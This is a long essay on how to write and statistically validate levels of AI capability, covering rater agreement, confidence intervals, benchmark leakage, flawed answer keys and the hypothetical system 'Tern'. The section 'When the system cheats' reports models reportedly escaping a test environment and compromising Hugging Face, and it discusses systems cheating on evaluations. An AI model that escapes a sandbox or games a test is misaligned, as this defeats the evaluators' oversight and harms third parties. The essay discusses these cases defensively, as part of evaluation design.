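Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. This took 289,944 ratings, too many for people to make in a reasonable time, so the AI model GPT-4o made them. The team then gave the questions to 15 language models.

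To measure one ability, the team keeps only questions where no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. It calculates the system's success rate at each level of demand, fits a falling S-shaped curve, and reads off the level at which the system succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, the result is 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

The measured ability depends less on the choice of questions than an ordinary score does. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest ones 500 times would lower its score to below 40%, but the curve would not move and the ability would still be 4.3.

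An ability of 4 means that a system succeeds at about half the tasks at level 4, as with METR's 50% time horizon. An employer who needs 90% success would have to use the level at which the system succeeds at 90% of tasks, which is lower. Readers can't tell from the words "operates at level 4" which success rate a developer has used.

### How closely the raters agreed

Five people tested the wording on 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating every question. To measure agreement, Zhou and colleagues used an index called r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected if raters chose levels at random:

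r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings)

With six levels, random ratings have a variance of 35/12, or about 2.92. Three raters who choose 3, 3 and 4 have a variance of 0.33, which gives an agreement index of 0.89. If they choose 2, 3 and 4, the variance is 1 and the index is 0.66, below the 0.7 that researchers usually regard as good agreement.

Agreement among the raters averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.70 for knowledge of the social sciences to 0.91 for attention, verbal comprehension and natural science. The raters then met to settle differences of two levels or more, and used a majority vote for smaller ones. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting consensus averaged 0.86 and was at least 0.75 on every scale. The paper calls this figure an r_WG score in one place and a correlation in another. GPT-4o's higher average doesn't mean it is a more consistent rater than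 a person, because the human figure measures agreement between individuals before the meeting, while GPT-4o's measures agreement with a consensus that had already removed many individual mistakes.

These are good results for such abstract scales, but they carry a large caveat because all five raters co-wrote the paper. They may have agreed partly because they had discussed what the levels meant, and an inspector who has only the text might do worse.

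The raters' reasons for disagreeing are useful to anyone writing a level description. Some raters misread terms that weren't in their everyday language, and some lacked the knowledge to judge a hard question. Cultural differences affected what people counted as common knowledge. A few ratings made no sense even to the rater who gave them, perhaps because the rater had been tired.

An index of 0.89 also allows one of three raters to be a level away from the others. That has little effect on an average over thousands of questions, but it is a serious problem if a contract takes effect at Expert and one of three inspectors rates the system Competent.

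### When agreement is an illusion

The August 2026 study *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* adapted the method to abilities needed at work. It also began with 18 scales, and two models from different companies, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated the questions. On two scales, prospective memory (remembering to do something later) and attention with inhibitory control, the models' ratings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of 0.09 or less. The researchers dropped both scales.

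Attention had been among the best scales in the ADeLe trial. This shows that a writer can't assume raters will agree on a description just because somebody else's description of a similar ability worked. It doesn't show that either description was better, because the two studies used different definitions, questions, raters and measures of agreement.

Correlations on the 16 surviving scales ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. Even on the weaker scales, the models were within one level of each other on at least 74% of the questions. Such closeness is weak evidence of agreement when the ratings span only two levels, because two raters who choose between levels 1 and 2 by tossing a coin are always within one level of each other. For language, 97% of the questions in the test battery were at level 1 or 2.

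The same illusion can arise when people place AI systems. Suppose two raters each judge 100 systems, and each puts 90 at Competent and 10 at Expert. They agree on 84 of the 100. Raters who chose at random in the same proportions would agree on about 82, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

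The two raters agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. They agreed on only two Expert systems, and their agreement looks stronger than it is because they both rated 82 systems Competent.

Some of the models' disagreements followed a pattern, with GPT-4o giving higher ratings for cognitive flexibility and Gemini for knowledge of facts and concepts. The researchers averaged the two models' ratings, which is sensible when one rater is stricter than another, but it cannot show that a person would interpret the scale the same way. They leave a comparison with human performance for later work.

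### Whether the levels predict anything

Raters should agree on a system's level, but the level should also help predict what the system will do, because raters can agree perfectly on something useless, such as the number of commas in a question.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a simple statistical predictor to estimate, from a question's levels, whether each language model would answer it correctly. The predictor's inputs also included the probability that a guess would be wrong. They measured how often the predictor assigned a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong, so random predictions would score 0.5. They compared the predictor with a version of Llama trained on the full text of the questions.

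| Questions to predict | Using the levels | Using the full text |
|---|---|---|
| similar to those in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| from tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 |

These figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones. The levels predicted as well as the full text on familiar material and better on unfamiliar benchmarks, where predictions are most valuable. This is the best evidence so far that written levels can describe something real about a system's behaviour, at least for exam-style questions. Few of the questions required anything like a week of work with other people.

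### The empty top of the scale

The method is weakest at the upper levels. Zhou and colleagues had very few good questions at 5+, and the best models of early 2025 got a fair share of those right. Some of these models therefore received ability scores above 5, where there were no further levels to test. To make the success curve come down, the team added an artificial point at level 20 with no successes and gave it half of the total weight. An ability score of 5.5 therefore depends partly on the assumption that models would fail at level 20, for which no tasks exist.

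The proposed remedy is a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10, which raters would apply only to tasks they had already placed at 5+. Old ratings would stay valid, and raters would not have to choose among 11 levels at once. However, someone would still have to find tasks at these higher levels. After the workplace study combined its scales into eight, none of the 19,576 questions it had collected reached level 5 on any of them.

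### Levels for engineers

A writer can also define levels by the kind of work, as the driving standard does. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (Neema, Jha and colleagues, 2025) uses six levels adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of what students learn to do. The researchers work at P-1 AI, a company that wants AI to do an engineer's job, and illustrate the levels mostly with a four-motor delivery drone.

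| Level | Sample question | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Remember | what is the equation for a propeller's thrust? | automatically |
| 2: Understand | what are this drone's propeller parameters? | automatically |
| 3: Apply | how much more thrust would 20-inch propellers give than 18-inch ones? | automatically |
| 4: Analyse | why might this drone have too little thrust to take off? | simulate the proposed repair |
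| 5: Create | design a drone that carries 6 kg and hovers for at least 12 minutes | check the requirements, partly by simulation |
| 6: Reflect | which of your assumptions might explain a disappointing flight test? | often needs human judges |

Raters can easily tell calculating a drone's thrust from designing a drone, so they should find these boundaries easier to apply than those between "nuanced" and "profound". However, the levels don't measure difficulty. Recalling an obscure safety regulation may be harder than designing a simple bracket, and a system could design the bracket without being able to recall the regulation.

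Two of the sample questions are easier than the levels they illustrate, because a system could answer both well without ever noticing a fault unprompted. At level 4, Neema and colleagues expect a system to detect errors in a design, but they tell it in the question that the thrust may be too low. At level 6, they expect a system to recognise flaws in its own work, but they tell it in the question that the design has failed.

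The model answer at level 5 has a different problem. It recommends motors that each draw 19 to 21 amps and a battery of 12,000 milliamp-hours, and expects 12 to 14 minutes in the air. Four motors at 19 amps draw 76 amps, so the battery would last

12 / 76 × 60 ≈ 9.5 minutes

and less at 21 amps. If the stated current is the current while hovering, as the thrust figure beside it implies, the model answer fails the 12-minute requirement. A rater who relied on it could mark a correct design wrong. The mistake is small and easy to repair, but a second engineer with a calculator would have found it before publication.

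### What language teachers worked out

People have been describing levels of human ability for much longer than levels of AI. The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR) sorts learners into six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most proficient. It describes each level by what a learner can do, such as follow a short talk on a familiar subject.

The 2001 edition says such statements should be positive, definite, clear, brief and independent. A positive statement describes what learners can do instead of what they can't. A definite statement names a concrete task or degree of skill, and the framework warns against separating levels by swapping "some" for "many" or "fairly broad" for "very broad". An independent statement makes sense without the levels on either side, so a teacher can answer yes or no to whether a learner meets it.

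The OECD's social scale often fails these tests. Its level 5 description has just over 100 words and covers memory, identity, emotion, perception and problem solving, so a rater can't give it a single yes or no. At level 3, social problem solving "becomes more sophisticated", which a rater can't interpret without reading level 2. A percentile isn't independent either, since it depends on how other people perform.

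The framework's statements also went through a trial. In a Swiss research project in the 1990s, almost 300 teachers judged about 2,800 learners against draft statements. The researchers analysed the judgements with the Rasch model, which puts people and statements on one scale:

probability that the learner can do it = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Here *a* is the learner's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the statement. The probability is 50% when the two are equal and 88% when the learner's ability is two units higher. The researchers estimated each difficulty from the judgements, so a statement's place on the scale depended on how teachers used it rather than on what its author intended.

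The same approach would be harder with AI systems. It works for language learners because most of them find roughly the same things difficult, so the order of the statements holds from one class to the next. An AI system with uneven abilities might meet a statement at the top and fail one near the bottom. The group of systems also changes every few months, and Zhou and colleagues reject methods that depend on a population of AI models because adding new models can change the results for old ones. It would make more sense to estimate difficulty from people's performance, where enough capable people exist, and then check whether AI systems follow the same order.

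### Having somebody else sort the examples

Employers had a similar problem with ratings such as "good" and "excellent". In 1963, the psychologists Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall introduced a method for rating nurses in which short examples of behaviour mark the points on the scale. Scales of this kind became known as behaviourally anchored rating scales.

Experienced head nurses named the qualities that mattered and wrote examples of each. Other head nurses then decided which quality each unlabelled example showed. The psychologists discarded any example the nurses couldn't agree on. Judges rated the remaining examples on a scale from poor to excellent, and the psychologists also discarded those whose ratings varied widely.

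A description of AI levels needs both checks. In the table of behaviours above, an upper-level system notices faults that nobody has complained about, which comes under finding the problem, and questions instructions that are probably mistaken, which comes under asking. A system that won't pay an invoice a second time until somebody confirms the payment could be an example of either. Unless the writer decides which, one rater will count the example under both behaviours and another will count it under only one.

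Sorting the examples is worthwhile because it shows the writer which ones other people misunderstand, but it doesn't by itself prevent bad ratings. Frank Landy and James Farr reviewed decades of research on performance ratings in 1980 and found that the format of the scale made little difference to the quality of the ratings. Raters also need training and enough time to watch the work.

### A procedure for writing a level

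The steps below combine these methods. The running example is deciding when to interrupt a group, a task from level 4 of the OECD's social scale.

1. Write one behaviour per statement, with the situation and the result. "Decides when to interrupt a group" could become "points out a wrong figure in a meeting before the group acts on it". Remembering who promised what last week needs its own statement, because a system might do one and not the other.

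2. Delete the words that only intensify, then compare the statement with its neighbours. If "interrupts effectively" and "interrupts masterfully" both shrink to "interrupts", there is only one level. A real difference might be that the correct figure is in the lower-level system's notes, while the upper-level system has to realise from the discussion that two departments are counting different things.

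3. Add the limits. The system might have to speak up in at least 16 of 20 meetings that contain an error, and interrupt in no more than two of 20 that don't. State what counts as a hint from the people in the room.

4. Attach at least three example tasks to each level. One should repeat a task from the level below with a single condition changed, like the photographs of people with glasses. Include a near miss as well, such as a correct message that arrives ten minutes after the group has placed the order, and explain why it fails.

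5. Shuffle the examples, remove the labels and give them to ten people who had no part in the writing. Ask them to sort the examples by behaviour and then by level. Keep an example if at least nine people put it where the writer intended. If people were tossing a coin between two neighbouring levels, an example would pass this test about 1% of the time. With a threshold of eight, the figure is 5.5%, so about one in every 18 unclear examples would survive by luck.

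6. Have somebody else attempt every example and check the model answer, with a calculation or simulation where possible.

7. Give at least three new raters the same records of real work, and have them choose levels without talking to each other. The records should include several close to each boundary. Report agreement separately for each boundary, with a correction for chance, because raters who easily tell Emerging from Expert may be guessing between Expert and Exceptional.

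8. Ask the raters to explain their disagreements, and rewrite the statement. Test the new wording on different records with different raters, since the first group now knows what the writer meant.

9. Check the order of the levels against results from people and from several AI systems. If systems regularly pass the level 5 tasks and fail those at level 4, the tasks may be in the wrong order, or the scale may be measuring two abilities.

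10. Publish the text with a version number, the agreement figures and the evidence for each statement. von Davier (2026), in *The Computational Assessment Stack*, suggests labels for the links between a test question and the skill it is supposed to measure: asserted by experts, confirmed by data, or contested by data. The same labels would suit example tasks. Many at the upper levels would have to start as "asserted by experts", which is fine as long as the reader can see it.

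Von Davier, who works at the language-learning company Duolingo, also wants specifications that software can read and enforce. A program could then reject an example task that lacks a level or a time limit. She points out that such a check only shows that a question conforms to the specification, so somebody still has to find out whether the specification is any good.

The trials in steps 7 and 8 will take the most time at the upper levels. Zhou and colleagues' raters usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale. The record of a three-week project might take a full day to read, so three raters who each read 30 records would need 90 working days in total. A writer with a smaller budget could limit some statements to what raters can check in a short document, such as the log of interventions or the final accounts, and have them read only that.

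## A worked example: rewriting "Expert" and "Exceptional" and testing a claim

On the Levels of AGI scale, only nine percentile points separate Expert from Exceptional. The two descriptors below specify what the scale leaves to the evaluator. They are illustrations that nobody has yet tested in the rater trials described above, so every number in them is open to challenge.

A writer should settle the purpose first. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from educational testing to the design of AI benchmarks. Designers using this method state what they are testing, who will use the results and how those people should interpret them. For each later choice, they describe what they chose, justify it and supply evidence that it works. Liu and colleagues found that three well-known language benchmarks generally lacked this justification and evidence.

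The purpose here is to tell employers and regulators whether a single AI system, with the tools its customers get, can do a wide range of non-physical professional work.

### The two descriptors

| Part | Expert (illustration, version 1.0) | Exceptional (illustration, version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90th percentile of adults with at least two years' paid experience of the work; at least 29 people per task | 99th percentile of the same group; at least 299 people per task |
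| Tasks | 200 held-out tasks, 20 in each of ten fields; each takes a professional between an hour and a working day; testers keep two of the fields secret until the test | the same 200 tasks, plus 20 projects that take a professional at least three weeks |
| Coverage rule | reaches the pass mark on at least 80% of tasks, shown with a two-sided 95% Wilson interval; passes at least 12 of 20 tasks in every field; passes learning and asking | the same rule with the higher pass mark; specialists also accept at least 16 of the 20 projects |
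| Learning (compulsory) | keeps a taught procedure for a month and follows corrections to it | also adapts the procedure to a second office after at most three examples |
| Asking (compulsory) | asks about the gap in at least 45 of 50 incomplete jobs, and asks needlessly in at most 5 of 50 complete ones | also questions at least 45 of 50 instructions that are complete but mistaken |
| Finding the problem | traces at least 16 of 20 complaints to their cause without being told where to look | without any complaint, finds at least four of five planted faults, with at most two false alarms, and ranks them by importance |
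| Permitted help | a person may divide a project into day-long jobs and answer questions about the client's wishes | people set the goals and permissions, answer questions about the client's wishes and review the final result |
| Tools | web search, a notes file and the professionals' usual software; the professionals have no AI assistant | the same |
| Reliability | repeats at least 80% of its passes on a second run | repeats at least 99% of them |
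| Anchor task | a customer complains about wrong invoices, and the system repairs the discount rule that caused them | the owner asks for a quarter's accounts, and the system points out the faulty rule and a bill paid twice, and says which to fix first |
| Refuted by | in an outside test, 148 or fewer passes out of 200, or questions about 40 or fewer of the 50 incomplete jobs; proof of undeclared help | the same results, or 12 or fewer accepted projects |

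The ten fields might include bookkeeping, contracts, software, translation and customer service. Without the minimum of 12 passes in each field, a system could fail every translation task and eight others and still pass 172 of the 200. Learning and asking are required at every level above Emerging.

The asking test is longer than the 20-job version described earlier because a system that fails it now loses its level. With only ten incomplete jobs and a pass mark of nine, a system that asks about 70% of the gaps would pass by luck about 15% of the time. With 50 incomplete jobs and a pass mark of 45, it would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts.

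The coverage rule is stricter than "90th percentile" sounds. A lawyer at the 90th percentile overall has good and bad days, and would probably reach the 90th-percentile mark on many contracts but not on 80% of them. A writer who thinks this is too strict can lower the 80%, but only before the test.

Exceptional is also far more expensive to test. At GDPval's average of $361 for a professional's work on one task, the human samples would cost about $2.1 million for Expert and $21.6 million for Exceptional, excluding the cost of the projects. Twenty projects are too few for much confidence, since 16 acceptances out of 20 are compatible with a long-run acceptance rate anywhere from 58% to 92%. But even 20 three-week projects would take more than a year of a professional's time.

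### Telling the levels apart without percentiles

An observer could tell the levels apart without the percentiles in the table, just by recording whether anybody mentioned a fault before the system did. The Expert anchor task begins with a customer who has noticed something wrong. In the Exceptional anchor task, nobody has noticed a fault, and the owner may believe the accounts are fine.

Expert and Exceptional also differ visibly in the help they permit. If the log shows that a manager divided the work into day-long jobs, the system hasn't met the Exceptional descriptor, however good the finished accounts are.

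A system can also meet only one of the two requirements, the percentile or the behaviour. A system that reached the 99th-percentile mark on 180 of the 200 tasks but looked for faults only after a complaint would stay at Expert, because its work is superb only when somebody else has found the problem. A system that noticed every planted fault but wrote at the 92nd percentile would also stay at Expert.

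Each anchor task needs a near miss. In the near miss for Expert, the system corrects the customer's invoices but leaves the discount rule unchanged, so next month's invoices are wrong again. In the one for Exceptional, the system finds the faulty rule and the double payment but reports them only on page 14 of a list of 60 suspicious entries.

### Why 170 passes fall short and 172 are enough

Suppose a developer claims that its system, Tern, is Expert. Tern reaches the pass mark on 170 of the 200 tasks, or 85%. This is above 80%, but the 200 tasks are only a sample of the work in those fields, and Tern might have done worse on a different 200.

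A confidence interval shows how much difference the choice of tasks could make. For pass-or-fail results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compares methods for small AI evaluations, recommends the Wilson interval. With *n* tasks, a share *p* of passes, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

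For Tern's 170 passes, the lower end is

(0.85 + 0.0096 − 0.0504) / 1.0192 ≈ 0.794

which is below 80%, so the test hasn't established that Tern meets the bar.

| Passes out of 200 | Score | 95% Wilson interval | The 80% requirement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 74% | 67.5% to 79.6% | refuted |
| 160 | 80% | 73.9% to 85.0% | undecided |
| 170 | 85% | 79.4% to 89.3% | undecided |
| 172 | 86% | 80.5% to 90.1% | met |

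A result of 171 falls short by a hair, at 79.95%. The cut-off can also be found more directly. A system whose true rate was exactly 80% would average 160 passes, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 5.66. The score has to exceed that average by 1.96 standard deviations:

160 + 1.96 × 5.66 ≈ 171.1

so 172 is the first whole number that qualifies. A system with a true rate of 80% would get there by luck only about 2% of the time.

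Tern's developer might object that two tasks shouldn't decide the matter, and might prefer the textbook interval, which is based on the central limit theorem. Its lower end is 80.05% for 170 passes, so Tern would qualify. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. One fault of the formula is that the interval shrinks to nothing as a score nears 0% or 100%. If a system passed all 200 tasks, the formula would put its true success rate at exactly 100%, whereas the lower end of the Wilson interval is 98.1%.

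Even with the Wilson formula, 170 passes if the evaluator uses a one-sided interval, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at the lower end and gives a lower bound of 80.4%. One-sided and two-sided intervals are both legitimate, and both fit the phrase "with 95% confidence", so the descriptor has to name one.

Systems that are only slightly better than the bar will often fail under this rule. If Tern's true rate is 85%, it has only about a 39% chance of passing at least 172 tasks. A system with a true rate of 90% has a 97% chance. With 1,000 tasks the cut-off would be 825, and an 85% system would pass about 99% of the time. A developer whose system passes 170 tasks should therefore ask for a larger test, with new tasks and a cut-off set beforehand, instead of repeating the old test until the system passes.

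### One failed ability

Now suppose Tern passes 172 tasks, including at least 12 in every field, but asks about the missing information in only 31 of the 50 incomplete jobs. It guesses in the other 19. For example, it invents a delivery address for one customer and pays a supplier in the wrong currency.

The coverage rule places Tern at Emerging, because Competent and Expert both require a system to ask for missing information. The 200 tasks came with complete instructions, which many real jobs lack, so a drop of two levels is reasonable even though Tern matches very good professionals on 86% of the tasks. An employer whose staff already check every request for gaps may decide that this weakness hardly matters, and can use the task score to judge Tern.

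Tern's asking score of 31 out of 50 also refutes the claim, because a score that low would be almost impossible if Tern asked about 90% of gaps in the long run. 170 passes would only have left the claim undecided.

To protect further against a lucky pass, Chojecki scores each family of abilities by the system's worst result on any set of tests in that family. For asking, this could mean testing the system by email and in conversation, then counting the lower result. This seems right for a compulsory ability, as long as every set of tests is sound, because a single bad set would decide the level.

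### How to write the finding

NIST, the US standards agency, has a compact format that evaluators could copy. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives each model's identity, the date, the version of the test set, and the score with its 95% interval. A level needs a little more, because readers also have to know about the people, the help and the exceptions. Tern's finding might read:

> Tern 2.1 is Emerging under version 1.0 of the descriptors. We tested it from 2 to 30 November 2026. It reached the 90th-percentile pass mark on 172 of 200 held-out tasks (86%; 95% interval 80.5% to 90.1%), which is enough passes for Expert. It does not qualify for Expert or Competent because it asked about what was missing in only 31 of 50 incomplete jobs, and both levels require 45. Tern passed 148 of 160 tasks in the eight announced fields and 24 of 40 in the two secret ones. It repeated 150 of its 172 passes on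 a second run. It had web search, a notes file and the same software as the professionals, who had no AI assistant. Nobody gave hints. The interval reflects the choice of tasks but not errors in the grading or in the pass marks, which depend on 29 professionals per task. The developer paid for the test but did not see the tasks or mark the work.

The last paragraph of the finding matters because an interval can make a result look more certain than it is. The Wilson interval doesn't show, for example, whether a translation task was badly written. Burnell and colleagues list poor tasks, tests that don't isolate the intended ability, and random variation between runs as sources of uncertainty.

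A reader also needs to know whether 86% describes the 200 tasks or all work of that kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that benchmark reports may confuse different notions of performance. NIST tested a statistical model on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method estimates accuracy on the wider population of questions and the difficulty of each question. For Tern, it could show whether the 16 failures in the secret fields came from harder tasks or weaker skills.

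### When the tasks leak

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of AI programming, contained 500 real faults from 12 open-source projects, so both the faults and their repairs were public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's staff considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description never clearly asked for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

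OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

Leaks needn't be that widespread to change a level. If ten of Tern's 172 passes were on leaked tasks, removing those tasks would leave 162 passes out of 190. The lower end of the interval would then be 79.5%, so the task requirement would be undecided again.

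The main remedy is to write new tasks and keep them private. In July, NIST (2026) launched a US programme that tests volunteers' models on blind data in a sealed-off environment, so developers can't train on the test. But tasks may not stay private if a developer's computers process them, because the developer could keep a copy. Testers can run the system on their own machines if the developer allows it, and otherwise retire tasks after use.

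### When the answer key is wrong

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also covered 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that accepted only one way of writing the repair. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the instructions, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

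That comes to 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the 500. A system that solved all the sound problems and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so errors in the answer key accounted for much of the apparent room for improvement.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that one too a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while a panel of five engineers per task put the number at 249.

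Some of the broken tasks reject correct work, and others accept incomplete work because their tests check too little. The top score had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, which is 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks are sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken ones. Some of these may have been proper solutions to badly written tasks, but we can't tell how many from the score.

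If correct work were marked wrong on 60 of Tern's 200 tasks, a flawless system would score 70% and no system could be Expert. Evaluators should therefore have someone else attempt every task first, as the drafting procedure requires, and check the marking again after the test. They need to recheck passes as well as failures. In the version where Tern passed 170 tasks, overturning two of the 30 failures would make it Expert, but rechecking the passes might show that three were marked too generously. The audit of SWE-bench Verified examined only tasks that a model had trouble with, so it was much more likely to find harsh marking than lenient marking.

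### When the system cheats

A system can also pass by attacking the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* mentions a 2026 case in which OpenAI models reportedly escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident led to calls for more realistic test environments that give models fewer chances to manipulate the evaluation.

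Those two aims conflict. A bookkeeper has internet access, so a test without it is less realistic. But internet access also gives the system a way out of the test environment. For Tern, the testers could provide web search through a service that only returns pages, and keep the answers and the scoring program on a separate machine. They should also read the records of a sample of passes, since a system that found the answer key would have no failures to investigate.

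The descriptor should state that a run in which the system cheats counts as a failure. Suppose Tern passes 170 tasks without cheating, fails 24 and cheats on six. If the testers discard the six, Tern has passed 170 out of 194 and the lower end of the interval rises above 80%, so cheating would have helped Tern even though the testers caught it.

### When the grader has an interest in the result

Three generous marks would raise Tern from 169 passes to 172, so it matters who marks the work. The people most able to run a difficult test are often the developers, who also gain most from a good result. An early version of *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, said that a "confident credible statement by its developers" could settle that AGI had arrived, without a demonstration. In a dispute, the question's author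 and two experts he chose would vote.

Repeating a developer's test is one safeguard. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit CAIS reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. CAIS did this to validate its own testing software, but the match is also some evidence that OpenAI had reported its results correctly. The match couldn't show that the tasks were good, and OpenAI later found that about 30% of them were flawed.

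Ideally, outsiders hold the tasks, run the system and mark the work without knowing which answers came from a person. The finding should also list who paid and who certified the result, as the governance audit in DAF-AGI does for definitions. If an AI model marks the work, evaluators have to check its marking too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

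### Meeting the criteria without the ability

All of these remedies assume that the criteria are right. A deeper objection is that developers will target any exact criterion and may meet it without building the ability it was meant to indicate. A commenter on *Annual AGI Benchmarking Event*, a proposal for a public contest, worried that people are good at making numbers go up and would chase any well-publicised benchmark.

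The Metaculus question is a good test of this objection because its criteria are so specific. One unified system has to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
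- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

The author anticipated part of this objection by requiring the system to be "unified", meaning that it can, for instance, explain its exam answers or describe its progress in the game. This is meant to stop a developer from combining four specialised programs. But a developer could train one unified system on exactly these four tasks, and the result would not show whether it could keep accounts.

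A capable model can also fail the criteria. A model that does research-level mathematics would fail the SAT criterion if its training data included 12 old exams, and outsiders could rarely check whether it did. A model that refuses to pretend to be human would fail the Turing test however intelligent it was. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers that criterion the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, with judges who are trying to expose the machine.

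The forecasts suggest that people were predicting when the question's criteria would be met more than when AI would have the ability. Anthony's 2020 Metaculus question, now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, had a median forecast of 2 May 2027 in July 2025, 17 October 2027 by the end of that October, and 23 August 2028 in July 2026. The forecast date became almost 16 months later in about a year, while AI systems improved quickly. Forecasters may have doubted that anyone would stage the right Turing test or prove what was in the training data.

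So exact criteria can measure the wrong thing. Vague criteria don't solve this, because a developer can claim to have met "advanced contextual understanding" whatever its system does. It is more useful to look for signs that a system has learned the test. Tern showed one such sign when it passed 92.5% of tasks in the fields its developer knew about and 60% in the fields that testers had kept secret. The secret fields might have been harder, but if professionals found them no harder, Tern's developer most likely prepared it for the announced fields.

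### Tasks chosen by a judge

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs several days of work to be done on a computer with internet access and ordinary software. Neither the system nor the human subject knows the job beforehand. The judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback while it takes calls. A system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

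Ng argues that developers end up tuning their models to any published test set, at least indirectly, and that a fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. He also makes the good criticism that programs in the Loebner competition, which used the original Turing test, fooled judges partly by imitating human typing errors, which has little to do with being useful at work. His version would test learning and feedback over several days, where other tests are weakest.

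Its weakness is that one success proves very little. A system that passed a single job could have a success rate as low as 5% and still fall within 95% confidence. To show a rate above 80%, it would need to pass 14 different jobs in a row:

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

If each job lasted three days, testing one system would take 42 days. The result would also depend on the judge. A sceptic who had heard about Tern's trouble with missing information could build the whole test around it, while a friendly judge could avoid it. Systems tested by different judges would face different jobs, so their results wouldn't be comparable.

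Testers could fix most of these problems and still keep the jobs secret. Several judges could write jobs and seal them before they know which system will take the test. A skilled professional would do each job under the same conditions to show whether it was reasonable. Testers could then draw jobs at random. With these changes, Ng's test would look much like the two secret fields in the descriptors, but with longer jobs. It would work best as an addition to the 200 tasks, which give a more precise result and let testers compare systems.

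### Revising a descriptor

Tern's results suggest an improvement to version 1.0, which combines the secret and announced fields in one score. Version 1.1 might require at least 28 passes out of 40 in the secret fields. Suppose Tern's developer had fixed the asking problem before the test, and Tern had been placed at Expert with its 24 passes in those fields. Applying the new rule to that placement would judge Tern by a standard set after it took the test.

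Some changes do affect an old result, though. If an answer key was wrong, the system never received the test that the descriptor specified. Correcting the key holds the system to the requirement it was tested under rather than giving it a new one.

| What changes | What happens to an earlier placement |
|---|---|
| an answer key turns out to be wrong | evaluators mark the task again for every system tested and publish both scores |
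| a task turns out to have leaked | evaluators remove it, recalculate, and mark the placement undecided if the interval now includes 80% |
| writers add a field, a rule or a higher pass mark | nothing; the change gets a new version number and applies to later tests |
| new professionals or better tools raise the human standard | nothing, for the same reason |
| the developer updates the system | the old placement stays with the old system, and the new one needs its own test |

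Corrections can introduce bias, because people look harder for mistakes when they dislike a result. Before publishing scores, evaluators should therefore announce how they will search for errors. Under the international guidance on automated evaluation, they should also record each change to a test, why they made it and how it affected the results.

A fixed timetable also helps. Chojecki wants testers to publish the required rate of improvement before each audit period begins. For the Expert descriptor, writers could collect proposed changes for a year and release them together, then test a few systems under the old and new versions to show how much harder the new one is.

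Metaculus changed the name of its question from "Artificial General Intelligence" to "weakly general AI" and kept the four criteria. The new name is a fairer label for a pronoun test, an exam, a video game and a conversation, but anyone who quotes an old forecast under the old name will seem to be talking about something more impressive. Metaculus did better when it wanted to cover a more demanding idea of general AI, because it opened a separate question with its own criteria and forecast and left the first one running.
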